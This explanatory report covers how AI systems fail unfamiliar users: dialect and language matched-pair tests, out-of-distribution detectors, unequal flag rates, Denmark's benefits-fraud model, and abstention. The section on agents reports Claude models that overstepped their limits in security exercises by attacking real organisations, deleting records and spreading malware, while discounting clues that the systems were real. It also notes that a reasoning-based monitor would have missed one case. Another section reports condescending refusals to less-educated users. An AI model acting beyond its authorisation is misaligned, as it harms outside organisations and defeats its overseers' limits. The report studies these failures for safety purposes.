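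Some would drop the term "out-of-distribution" for these models, since nobody can check whether an input qualifies and anyone can apply the term to a failure afterwards. The term can also suggest the wrong cause. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers. If unfamiliarity with the dialect caused the prejudice, larger models should have shown less of it. The researchers suspect that the models learned the prejudice from web text that mocks the dialect, which would make this closer to a problem of biased labels.

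*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* warns that even large models can get abruptly worse after a severe shift, such as a move to another language or to specialised jargon. A tester can make the term "out-of-distribution" precise by naming the reference set. For one task, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) treated passages of 10 to 64 words as familiar and passages of 128 words as out-of-distribution. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the difference in performance between two such sets as a standard measure.

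The term "out-of-distribution" is still useful if it means "unlike anything in our tests". Developers can check that claim, and testers can use it to decide what to test next, but it does not explain why a model failed.

### The matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, the tester asks the same question twice and changes one thing, such as the dialect, the language, the spelling or a stated fact about the user. The tester starts a new conversation for each version so the first answer cannot influence the second, then compares accuracy, refusals and tone.

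Suppose a tester puts 500 questions to a chatbot in standard English and in a dialect.

| | Right in dialect | Wrong in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard English | 380 | 50 |
| Wrong in standard English | 20 | 50 |

The chatbot gets 430 questions right in standard English (86 per cent) and 400 in dialect (80 per cent). The 430 questions with the same result in both versions reveal nothing about which version does better. If dialect made no difference, the other 70 should split roughly 35 to 35, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

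(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900/70 = 12.9

The usual 5 per cent threshold is 3.84, and chance alone would produce a value of 12.9 or more only about one time in 3,000. Treating the paired answers as two separate groups of 500 would give only 6.4, because differences in difficulty between questions would add noise to the comparison. The likely range for the true gap is 2.8 to 9.2 percentage points.

The test can also miss changes that cancel out. If the 70 questions had split evenly, the two accuracies would be equal and the statistic would be zero, even though the result differed between wordings for one question in seven. Some of those differences would have occurred anyway, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. Asking the standard version twice shows how many results change without any rewording.

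Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. If the chatbot got 50 questions right only in standard English, and refused to answer 40 of them in dialect, it probably knew those 40 answers, and teaching it more facts would not help. People who rate the tone of the answers should not know which version of the question produced them.

The test should also present text the way the real system will. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings was larger when the model saw both tweets together than when it rated each alone, although this did not hold consistently for every version of Llama, Meta's family of models.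 An employer that plans to have a model rank applicants should therefore test it on rankings.

### When the new wording changes the question

A matched pair is useful only if both versions contain the same request, and translation can easily change it. *HealMed* (2026) is a medical test in nine languages, built by 23 physicians and other medical experts. They rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, then corrected them. The corrections still changed measured accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, raising it on some sets of questions and lowering it on others. Shifts of that size could hide a real gap as large as those the best models showed, or create a false one.

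Rewriting a prompt within one language carries the same risk. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency. They graded each version on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). But a prompt with the lowest grade for content is vague or off-topic, so a worse answer to it may not reflect unequal treatment. The results for mechanics are better evidence, because spelling mistakes usually don't change what the user is asking for.

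Haq and Saldías's prompts show how hard it is to change only the dialect. Their standard instruction asked for a short response. The versions in African American English and Singaporean English also said that the user needed help, and the African American English version opened with "Yo". Refusals fell almost to zero with the dialect prompts, but the appeal for help or the informality could have contributed to the drop.

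Back-translation can partly check whether a model's label changes because of dialect or because of a translation error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used a model to translate real tweets from the dialect into standard English and back, then asked six open models to label each version positive, negative or neutral. If a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label but the standard version a different one, the dialect is a likelier cause than a translation error. This happened for between 13 and 48 per cent of the posts that passed the check, depending on the model.

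The lower figure, from Gemma 3, is more convincing because the model was otherwise very consistent. The published rates imply that it gave the same label to the two dialect versions of a post about 97 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1, which had the 48 per cent figure, seems to have done so for only about half of the posts. An unbiased model that chose among the three labels at random would show a change of 67 per cent on this measure.

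### What the 2024 studies found

Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from the study of language attitudes, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American or standard English and measured which words each model was likely to use to describe the speaker. One set of texts had 2,019 pairs of tweets with matched meanings. Another used unrelated tweets, which gave less control but kept the differences in topic that go with dialect in real life. The results were broadly the same for both sets.

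In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for the first group and 22.8 per cent for the second. A test that named the group would have missed the problem, because GPT-4's leading associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, but "suspicious" and "ignorant" when only the dialect gave a clue.

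*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user in front. Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker, against 3.61 per cent with no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. Of the refusals to less educated users that the researchers read, 43.74 per cent contained condescending or mocking language.

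Disadvantages could compound. In one comparison on science questions, Claude scored 95.6 per cent with no user biography, 94.8 for an educated Iranian, 91.7 for a less educated American and 69.3 for a less educated Iranian. The score fell by 0.8 points for Iranian origin alone, 3.9 for less education alone and 26.3 for both. A tester who varied one trait at a time would have missed the much larger combined drop.

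The researchers acknowledge that the biographies may have exaggerated the effect. One less educated user, Alexei, wrote in broken English about fishing in his Russian village, and Claude sometimes replied as if it were Alexei: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In those cases Claude may have read the biography as a role to play, which would be a fault in the prompt as well as the model. In other refusals, Claude clearly addressed the user and told him that a subject was outside his life experience.

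### Which gaps have narrowed

The leading models now differ little in accuracy between English and other widely used languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) tested four models in October 2025 on 433 engineering questions, both in the original Persian and in an English translation.

| Model | Right in English | Right in Persian | Right only in English | Right only in Persian |
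|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 30 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 48 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 37 | 38 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers also set a margin of 5 points in advance, and the data ruled out a larger difference for every model except Grok 4, which could have an English advantage of up to 6 points. The translations seem sound, since only five questions changed result in the same direction for three or more models.

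Even so, between 14 and 20 per cent of questions had different results in the two languages. The researchers ran each version once, so it is unclear how much of this was due to language and how much to chance. The models may also have been able to search the web. If they found published solutions, the test would understate any difference between the languages in what the models could work out for themselves.

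*HealMed* compares accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which have much less text online, with accuracy in English and five other major languages. The gap was only 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five commercial models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. It was larger for the other models, but this could not be seen from their average scores. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, both averaged about 65 per cent across the nine languages, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points. Models specialised for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

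Zulu was the hardest language, with accuracy across all 14 models 28.9 points lower than in English. When ten of the models wrote free answers to Zulu questions, 31 per cent of the answers were wholly or partly in another language. A clinic that chooses an open model for its price or privacy should test it in each language its patients speak.

Refusals have become rare in this kind of test. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 2 per cent of open medical questions in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused none in either language. It is less clear whether leading models still refuse people because of a stated background. Haq and Saldías found that models refused more often when the user said "I'm Black", but they tested only two small open models.

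Open models, at least, still give worse answers to prompts in less fluent English. Zhou and colleagues tested 34 of them on writing tasks and scored the answers out of five. Raising a prompt by one grade on a four-grade scale for a single aspect of fluency improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points. These gains are modest, but making a model ten times larger added only about 0.21 points, and a person's writing may be weak in several aspects at once. When the researchers compared prompts with closely matched meanings, better spelling and punctuation still improved the answers, but better grammar did not.

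The models rarely copied a user's spelling mistakes, but they mirrored weak organisation and limited vocabulary. A weak writer who asks for help with a job application may therefore get back a letter that is spelled correctly but poorly organised, and may be less able than a fluent writer to notice the problem.

Recent language models still show prejudice against dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026. He asked them yes-or-no questions about short texts, each in a standard English and an African American English version. On average, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower for the dialect versions when the question was whether the text was professional, and 31 points lower when it was whether the writer was hireable. The share was lower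 for dialect in all 19 models on both questions.

People also tend to call informal writing unprofessional, so some of the first gap may reflect an accurate guess about office conventions. Those conventions do not explain why 16 of the 19 models rated the dialect writers lower on intelligence. Törnberg made the dialect versions himself from only 35 texts, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

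Names had the opposite effect. When biographies differed only in the name, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors check most often but have done little about dialect. An audit that only swapped names on CVs would therefore find no bias against Black people in these models.

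It is harder to say how a model should reply. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) used real conversations, whereas most earlier tests relied on artificial or isolated text. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was very good at identifying features of the dialect but used them least when continuing a conversation. Using more dialect would not necessarily be better, as Claude's imitations of rural speech showed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect and found unrequested corrections hurtful. A fairer test of an editing tool is whether it keeps the user's dialect unless asked to change it.

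### Agents that misjudge their surroundings

A chatbot's bad answer mostly affects the person who asked, but an agent can harm people who have never used it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection and did not say which systems were off limits, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Harmful software from another model reached 15 outside systems.

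When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, after learning more, it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

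The evidence came from something like a matched-pair test. Researchers went back to a point in the record, changed what the model could see, and ran it again. With Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same output without the hours of work preceding it, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was therefore able to recognise the clues, but during the task it interpreted them in a way that let it carry on.

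Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated attacking it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. Testers should therefore separately vary whether the surroundings are real and whether the agent has permission.

Testers also need to repeat each run, because a model may behave differently the next time. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases.

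Newer models do better, though how much better is uncertain. In a simulated version of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true. They may have acted on the same biased reasoning or correctly recognised a test, and the two are hard to tell apart in a simulation.

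Anthropic had seen milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness before. But before release it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The unfamiliar setting exposed existing faults, and Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests. It expects that other gaps remain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate the incidents independently.

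Anthropic also checked whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on that reasoning and also treated the systems as simulated.

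## Recognising an unfamiliar case as it arrives

Tests before launch never cover every case a system will receive, so some organisations add a detector that examines each case as it arrives. The detector scores how unfamiliar the case looks and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar cases, because they have plenty of those and cannot collect examples of everything else. They score a few thousand cases kept out of training, then choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95 per cent of them. The detector will then flag about one familiar case in twenty, whichever score it uses. A better score catches more unfamiliar cases for the same number of false alarms.

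### Highest probability, energy and distance

The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. The detector flags a case when that probability is low. This requires nothing extra, but it discards useful information and misses many unfamiliar cases, because classifiers are often overconfident about them.

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives one photograph the class scores 10, 5 and 5, and another the scores 5, 0 and 0. The highest probability for the first photograph is

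e^10 / (e^10 + e^5 + e^5) = 1 / (1 + 2e^-5) = 0.987

For the second photograph it is e^5 / (e^5 + e^0 + e^0), which is also 0.987. Only the gaps between the class scores affect the result, and the leading score is 5 points ahead in both cases, even though the second photograph matched every label less well than the first.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

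energy = −log(sum of e^(class score))

The two photographs have energies of about −10.0 and −5.0, and the higher energy marks the less familiar case. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of the training examples, so the method works on an existing classifier. Liu and colleagues also showed why the highest probability hides the difference. The logarithm of that probability equals the energy plus the highest class score. Familiar cases tend to have a lower energy and a higher top score, so the two partly cancel out. In one real pair, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had highest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

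Engineers need to check whether a detector treats high or low energy scores as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) correctly treats higher energy as the sign. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula but states the opposite, so a detector built on that statement would flag the most familiar cases and accept the least familiar.

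Energy can be low even when a classifier scores two labels equally. Class scores of 10, 10 and 0 give an energy of −10.7, so the case looks slightly more familiar than the first photograph. The highest probability, at 0.5, would show the uncertainty between the two labels. Energy can also fail on inputs very far from the training data. If the leading class score keeps rising there, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more familiar.

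A distance score compares the new case directly with the training examples, for instance by measuring the distance to the fifth-nearest one. It can therefore flag a case that the classifier labels with high confidence. But the result depends on what the detector measures and in which units. A detector that compared photographs by sharpness and lighting would not flag a clear picture of a customer who cannot blink.

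Plain distance also marks everyone in a region with few examples as strange. The local outlier factor (LOF), a widely used alternative, roughly divides a case's distance from its neighbours by their distances from their own neighbours. If an applicant is 2 units from the nearest examples, and those examples are 2 units from their own neighbours, the ratio is 1 and the applicant looks ordinary. If those examples are instead 0.5 units from their neighbours, the ratio is 4 and the applicant looks unusual. LOF can still miss a group of strange cases that resemble one another, because each has close neighbours.

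### How well detectors work

One of the two measures researchers usually report is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a lower familiarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect detector 100.

The other measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Researchers count "familiar" as the positive answer, so an unfamiliar case that the detector accepts is a false positive. In ordinary terms that error is a miss, and the false alarms are the 5 per cent of familiar cases that the detector flags.

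Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on six other image collections.

| | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, average of six collections | 51.0% | 33.0% |
| AUROC, average of six collections | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| Missed, house numbers | 48.5% | 35.6% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 91.9% | 91.0% |

On house numbers, the energy score missed far fewer pictures but had a slightly lower AUROC. This can happen because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. A buyer who has already decided how many false alarms to tolerate should look at the misses. The results also depend on the network. The one that Hein and colleagues tested in 2018 missed 78 per cent of house numbers when it used the highest probability as its score.

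Training the model further to assign high energy to a large set of unrelated web pictures cut the average share missed to 3.3 per cent. This method is less useful for finding people whom a design left out, because the developers would first need examples of them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and a recent benchmark is much harder. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 pictures of faces for *Face4FairShifts* in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In one test they trained on three styles and treated the fourth as unfamiliar. Five detectors had average AUROCs between 64 and 66 per cent. Energy scored 65.5 and the highest probability 66.0, so energy no longer had the advantage. The detectors rated a face in a new style as less familiar than one in a known style only about two times in three, although a person could easily tell a sketch from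 a photograph.

Even a fairly good detector of unfamiliar cases produces mostly false alarms when those cases are rare, as a fraud model does when fraud is rare. If 1 per cent of applicants are unfamiliar to a system, a detector might miss a third of them and flag 5 per cent of the others. About 88 per cent of its flags would then be on applicants the system could have handled.

### Who gets flagged

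Suppose a bank's detector flags 5 per cent of 9,500 majority customers and 20 per cent of 500 minority customers. That is 475 majority and 100 minority customers, so the minority makes up 5 per cent of customers but 17 per cent of those flagged. The overall flag rate is 5.75 per cent, and a manager who saw only that figure would notice nothing wrong.

Setting the threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar cases does not prevent this. A detector that accepted all 9,500 majority customers and flagged all 500 minority customers would meet that target exactly.

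Detectors can even score well on standard benchmarks by behaving this way. In another of their tests, Lin and colleagues sorted faces into three age groups and treated the oldest group as the unfamiliar class, so a higher score meant that a detector was better at separating older people from everyone else. They also ran their test for new styles on FairFace, an older collection, using seven racial groups in place of styles. Two of the detectors had AUROCs of only 51 to 52 per cent there. These are poor benchmark scores, but they mean that the detectors could hardly tell people in the held-out group from the rest, which is reassuring for that group. Lin and colleagues do not report flag rates by sex or race for the detection tests, although the benchmark is about fairness.

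Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) explain in *FAIROD* why minorities are at risk of being flagged as outliers. Designers build outlier detectors to find statistically rare records, and members of a small group are rare by definition. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not solve this, because each detail that hints at it, such as a postcode, gives the detector another way to flag the same people. In their simulation, the smaller the minority was relative to the majority, the higher its members' outlier scores were.

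Group size is only one cause, and its effect depends on the detector. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers, then changed one group at a time in four ways. They tested LOF, an isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD, Shekhar and colleagues' fairer detector. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each record, and flags those it rebuilds badly.

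| Change to one group | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer members | The isolation forest flagged this group much more often; LOF flagged it less often |
| Fewer true outliers | With all four detectors, fewer of this group's flags were correct |
| Noisier measurements | All four wrongly flagged more of this group when the true outliers were scattered, but not when they were clustered |
| Many small subgroups | LOF wrongly flagged so many of this group that it eventually flagged nobody in the other; the isolation forest coped better |

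The detectors give opposite results for small groups because of how they work. An isolation forest repeatedly picks a feature, such as income, and cuts the data at a random value. It treats people as outliers if a few cuts separate them from everyone else. A random cut is ten times as likely to fall between two people whose incomes differ by €10,000 as between two whose incomes differ by €1,000. Members of a small group tend to be further apart, so the forest isolates them sooner. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares them with their equally scattered neighbours, so even the group's true outliers may look normal. An organisation that switched detectors could therefore reverse which group receives more of the wrong flags.

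Ding and colleagues argue that these differences can also arise without any fault in the data. In 2011 Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block people with uncommon names, which they presumed to be fake. Such a rule is more likely to block people from communities with more varied names, however accurately the company records those names. More data would help if the developers had sampled too few people from a group, but not if the group is naturally more varied.

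The simulations used simple, artificial data with one change at a time. They are good evidence of how each cause works but do not show how large the effects are in real systems.

FairOD is designed to flag groups at equal rates, but a detector could do that by flagging the right people in the majority and random people in the minority. If 5 per cent of each group were true outliers, 25 random flags among 500 minority customers would find about one of them. FairOD is therefore also designed to preserve an ordinary detector's ranking of people within each group, which assumes that this ranking is good. On data that included credit applications and hate speech, Shekhar and colleagues achieved nearly equal flag rates with about the same accuracy as ordinary detectors. In the later simulations, FairOD handled small groups well but still wrongly flagged more people in a group made up of many subgroups.

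### Setting a threshold for each group

A simpler remedy is to give each group its own threshold. The bank could loosen the threshold for minority customers until it flagged 5 per cent of them, which would be 25 people instead of 100. Minority customers would then make up 5 per cent of those flagged, the same as their share of all customers. The bank would not need to retrain anything or know which flags were correct.

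But the bank has to know each customer's group when it makes the decision. Shekhar and colleagues note that using group information in decisions is unlawful in many settings, including employment, so FairOD uses it only in training. Ding and colleagues reply that when groups really differ, treating them differently may be the only way to avoid unequal results. Both positions are reasonable, and the law that applies to an organisation determines which one it can follow.

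If the bank doesn't record ethnicity, it could infer it, for example from names. Suppose the software recognises 400 of the 500 minority customers. The bank flags 5 per cent of those 400 and still flags 20 per cent of the other 100, which comes to 20 people from each. The minority's flag rate falls only to 8 per cent, and half the flags fall on the fifth of minority customers the software missed. Guessing people's ethnicity is also intrusive, even when the guess is right.

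The threshold is uncertain for small groups. If the bank sets it so that 5 of 100 minority customers in a test are flagged, the rate among later customers could easily be between 2 and 10 per cent. Group thresholds also don't correct for differences between subgroups. The flag rate could be 5 per cent for "Asian customers" overall but 30 per cent for a small community within that category.

Equal flag rates can also be the wrong aim. If a flag leads to an accusation or a delay, flagging 75 fewer minority customers spares them a burden. But if a flag sends customers to staff who can read a photograph that the software can't, those 75 people lose that help. If the software is wrong about 40 per cent of them, 30 more people get a wrong answer. It would then be better to set the thresholds so that automatic decisions are about equally reliable in each group, even if the minority's flag rate stays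 higher.

### Denmark's search for unusual households

Organisations often treat an unfamiliar case as suspicious, though it may not be. For example, some identity checks have reported unfamiliar faces as fake. Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, built the same assumption into its search for fraud.

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes "Really Single", an isolation forest model that the Danish benefits authority intended to find people who claimed benefits as single but lived with a partner. Single people in Denmark can receive extra child allowance or a pension supplement. The model's known inputs include marital status, income, length of stay in the area, and the size of the home and its number of rooms. The authority redacted much of the documentation, but the inputs about housing and residence appear to carry considerable weight. The documents also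 describe using income to find people who probably earn too little to manage on their own.

An isolation forest is not trained on examples of fraud. It can find households that differ from most others, but the belief that such households are more likely to be cheating came from the officials who chose to use it this way. One official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. That is fairly good evidence that the register is wrong, because the flat could hardly hold them. A household made up of a grandmother, her children and her grandchildren may also be unusual, but it is plausible. The model's score does not distinguish implausible households from those that are only uncommon.

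Household patterns also differ between communities. Amnesty International cites a 2022 Danish study which found that 3 per cent of older people in the majority population lived in extended families with children and grandchildren. The figure was 14 per cent for older Arab residents, 22 per cent for those from Turkey and 41 per cent for those from Pakistan. A detector that counted such homes as unusual would affect older people from Pakistan nearly 14 times as often as those in the majority population.

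It is not known whether "Really Single" does this. Amnesty International asked for results broken down by demographic group, and the authority replied that it did not hold the demographic data and overwrote its lists of high-risk cases. Amnesty acknowledges that not holding the data protects privacy, but without it the authority cannot calculate its own flag rates by group. Amnesty recommends keeping aggregate statistics, which would allow that check without a permanent file on each person's ethnicity.

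The authority reported that 54 per cent of the cases its control unit opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. The other 46 per cent presumably involved fraud or error, which may well be a far higher share than among randomly selected claimants. The model could therefore help find wrong payments and still place most of the needless investigations on particular communities. Amnesty International goes too far in saying that the authority must ensure false positives do not occur, since no detector or caseworker could avoid them all.

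In its reply, Udbetaling Danmark rejected the finding that the models' design contains discriminatory structures, without elaborating. It said that its controls are lawful and proportionate, and that a caseworker reviews each case before the authority takes any action. That review is a safeguard against wrongly stopping someone's benefit, but people still face an investigation in which they may have to prove that they live alone. An official at Dane Age, an organisation for older people, said that pensioners become anxious about letters telling them of an investigation and can offer little proof beyond, say, their electricity or water use.

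The rule that caseworkers apply is also vague. The authority's guidelines let them treat two people as cohabiting even if the two are not in a relationship. A former head of a Danish citizens' service recalled an earlier investigation of a divorced couple who lived on different floors of one building. They shared an old car and ate together twice a week with their three children. He concluded that they had separate households and had simply made a good arrangement for the children.

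A second model, "Model Abroad", estimates how strong a claimant's ties are to other countries. The documents describe a process that starts with people who have medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area, then selects those with the most questionable living conditions. Unusual households therefore attracted more attention if their members also had foreign ties. The authority replied that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad and that citizenship alone counts for little. Amnesty International considers any use of such ties discriminatory.

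The authority could test its assumption by checking a random sample of single claimants and comparing the error rates of unusual and ordinary households, separately for each community. If unusual households were no more likely to have made a false claim, it would have no reason to investigate them for being unusual. If they were more likely, it could look for specific facts that indicate a false claim, such as a partner who is registered at another address but receives all their post at the claimant's home. A detector could still flag households that the fraud model was not built to assess. The flag should count as a warning about the model's score, not as evidence against the claimant.

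## Deciding what happens to a case the system cannot handle

After a detector flags an unfamiliar case, the organisation has to decide what happens to the person. It has five main options, and the best one depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much a delay would do.

| Option | When it makes sense | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide anyway | Errors are cheap or easy to reverse, or waiting is dangerous | Nobody notices the errors, because they look like ordinary answers |
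| Abstain | A wrong answer is much worse than no answer | For the person, no decision can amount to a refusal |
| Ask for more information | One particular fact is missing and the person can supply it | The system keeps asking for something the person cannot do |
| Pass the case to a person | Errors are costly and the case can wait | The reviewer is slow or simply repeats the system's answer |
| Offer a fallback route | The system will never work for this person | The route is hidden, slow or humiliating |

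Abstention, when a system declines to decide a case, is usually only a first step. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender that gathers more information about applicants for whom the model's prediction is uncertain, or sends them to a special credit committee. When a driverless car is one second away from an object, there is no time to consult anyone, so its designers have to choose a safe default beforehand, such as braking.

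Defaults matter in slower decisions too. While a benefits agency checks an unusual claim, it can pay the claimant provisionally or pay nothing. The agency may lose some money if it pays provisionally, but a claimant who gets nothing can lose their home. Michigan's agency chose a much worse default when it made a fraud finding against anyone who did not return its questionnaire.

Suppose a wrong decision on a loan costs €500 in all, and a human review costs €20 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Each review then costs an average of 20 + 0.05 × 500 = €45. If p is the chance that the system is wrong, deciding automatically costs an average of €500p, so review is cheaper when p is above 9 per cent. If the review takes a week and the delay costs the applicant another €60, the cut-off rises to 21 per cent. A faster review would therefore make many more cases worth checking.

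The result also depends on whose costs the lender counts. If the applicant bears €400 of the €500 and the lender ignores that, the cut-off without a delay rises from 9 to 25 per cent, and many applicants who need a review will not get one. For p, the lender should use the error rate that reviewers found in similar cases, because the system's own estimate of its error is often far too low on unfamiliar cases.

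### How abstention can widen a gap

A system that abstains when its confidence is low usually becomes more accurate overall on the cases it still decides, but it can become less accurate for one group.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with no abstention | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 970 of 1,100 (88%) |
| Cases the system declines | 40 right, 60 wrong | 20 right, 5 wrong | 60 right, 65 wrong |
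| Right among the rest | 860 of 900 (96%) | 50 of 75 (67%) | 910 of 975 (93%) |

Overall accuracy rises by five points, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 29. Low confidence was a good sign of error in group A, where 60 of the 100 declined cases were wrong. In group B only 5 of the 25 declined cases were wrong, so the system was right in 80 per cent of the cases it was unsure of and only 67 per cent of those it was confident about. It also declined 25 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A, so group B has to wait more often.

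Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found widening gaps between groups in five datasets. The tasks were to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, tell waterbirds from landbirds, find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, detect toxic online comments, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset contains a misleading clue. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

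In one study, researchers grouped cases by the combination of correct answer and misleading clue, then raised the confidence a model needed before it would answer. The model's average accuracy on the cases it answered improved in all five datasets. Accuracy for the group that started lowest fell steadily in the hair-colour dataset, and both rose and fell in the bird, X-ray and comment datasets. In the sentence-pair dataset, that group's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model declined half of all cases, but the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

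They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group. In the table above, such a model would keep 94 per cent of the right answers and half of the wrong ones in each group, and group B's accuracy would be 81 per cent instead of 67. The real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst-off group.

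### The margin distribution

The explanation lies in what Jones and colleagues call the margin. This is the model's confidence in an answer, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A confidence threshold t removes every case with a margin between −t and t. Accuracy on the remaining cases is

share above t / (share above t + share below −t)

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group that starts at 90 per cent accuracy has an average margin of 1.28. With a threshold of 1, 61 per cent of its cases are confidently right and 1 per cent confidently wrong, so accuracy on the cases that pass the threshold rises to 98 per cent. A group that starts at 40 per cent has an average margin of −0.25. With the same threshold, 11 per cent of its cases are confidently right and 23 per cent confidently wrong, so accuracy falls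 to 32 per cent.

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time and lowers it otherwise. If group B's margins in the table followed a bell curve, declining a quarter of its cases would raise its accuracy from 70 to about 75 per cent. Its accuracy falls instead because its margins are lopsided, with a cluster of confident errors. The worst-off groups in the bird and X-ray data were also lopsided in this direction, so the theory does not predict how abstention will affect them.

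The researchers then trained models to reduce the error of whichever group was performing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. These models were about equally accurate across groups before they abstained. As they abstained more, accuracy for the worst-off group rose consistently, at about the rate of the imaginary model, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray data.

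The training also made the groups' margins much more alike, which equal starting accuracy does not guarantee. Two groups that both start at 80 per cent accuracy could still diverge if one has more confident errors, so an organisation should measure each group's accuracy at the threshold it will use. The training method also requires data on each person's group, which many organisations do not record.

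The same problem arises when a system predicts amounts. Shah and colleagues predicted patients' annual medical expenses and let the model decline the cases it was least certain about. This improved its predictions for women, the majority in the data, but worsened them for men. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the model learning which cases are hard to predict mostly from the majority, then applying that to everyone. A feature that makes costs harder to predict in one group may make them easier to predict in another.

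### Making confidence mean the same in every group

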